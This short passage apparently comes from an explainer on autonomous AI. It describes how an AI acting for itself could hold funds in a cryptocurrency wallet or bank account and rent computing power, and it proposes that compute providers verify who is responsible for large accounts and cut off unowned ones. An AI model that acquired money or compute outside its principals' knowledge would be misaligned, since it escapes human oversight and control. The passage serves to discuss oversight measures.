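An AI acting for itself could keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, or perhaps in a bank account if it had legal personality. It would also need a company willing to rent it computing power. Such companies could check who is responsible for each large account, as banks do, and cut off any that nobody takes responsibility for.
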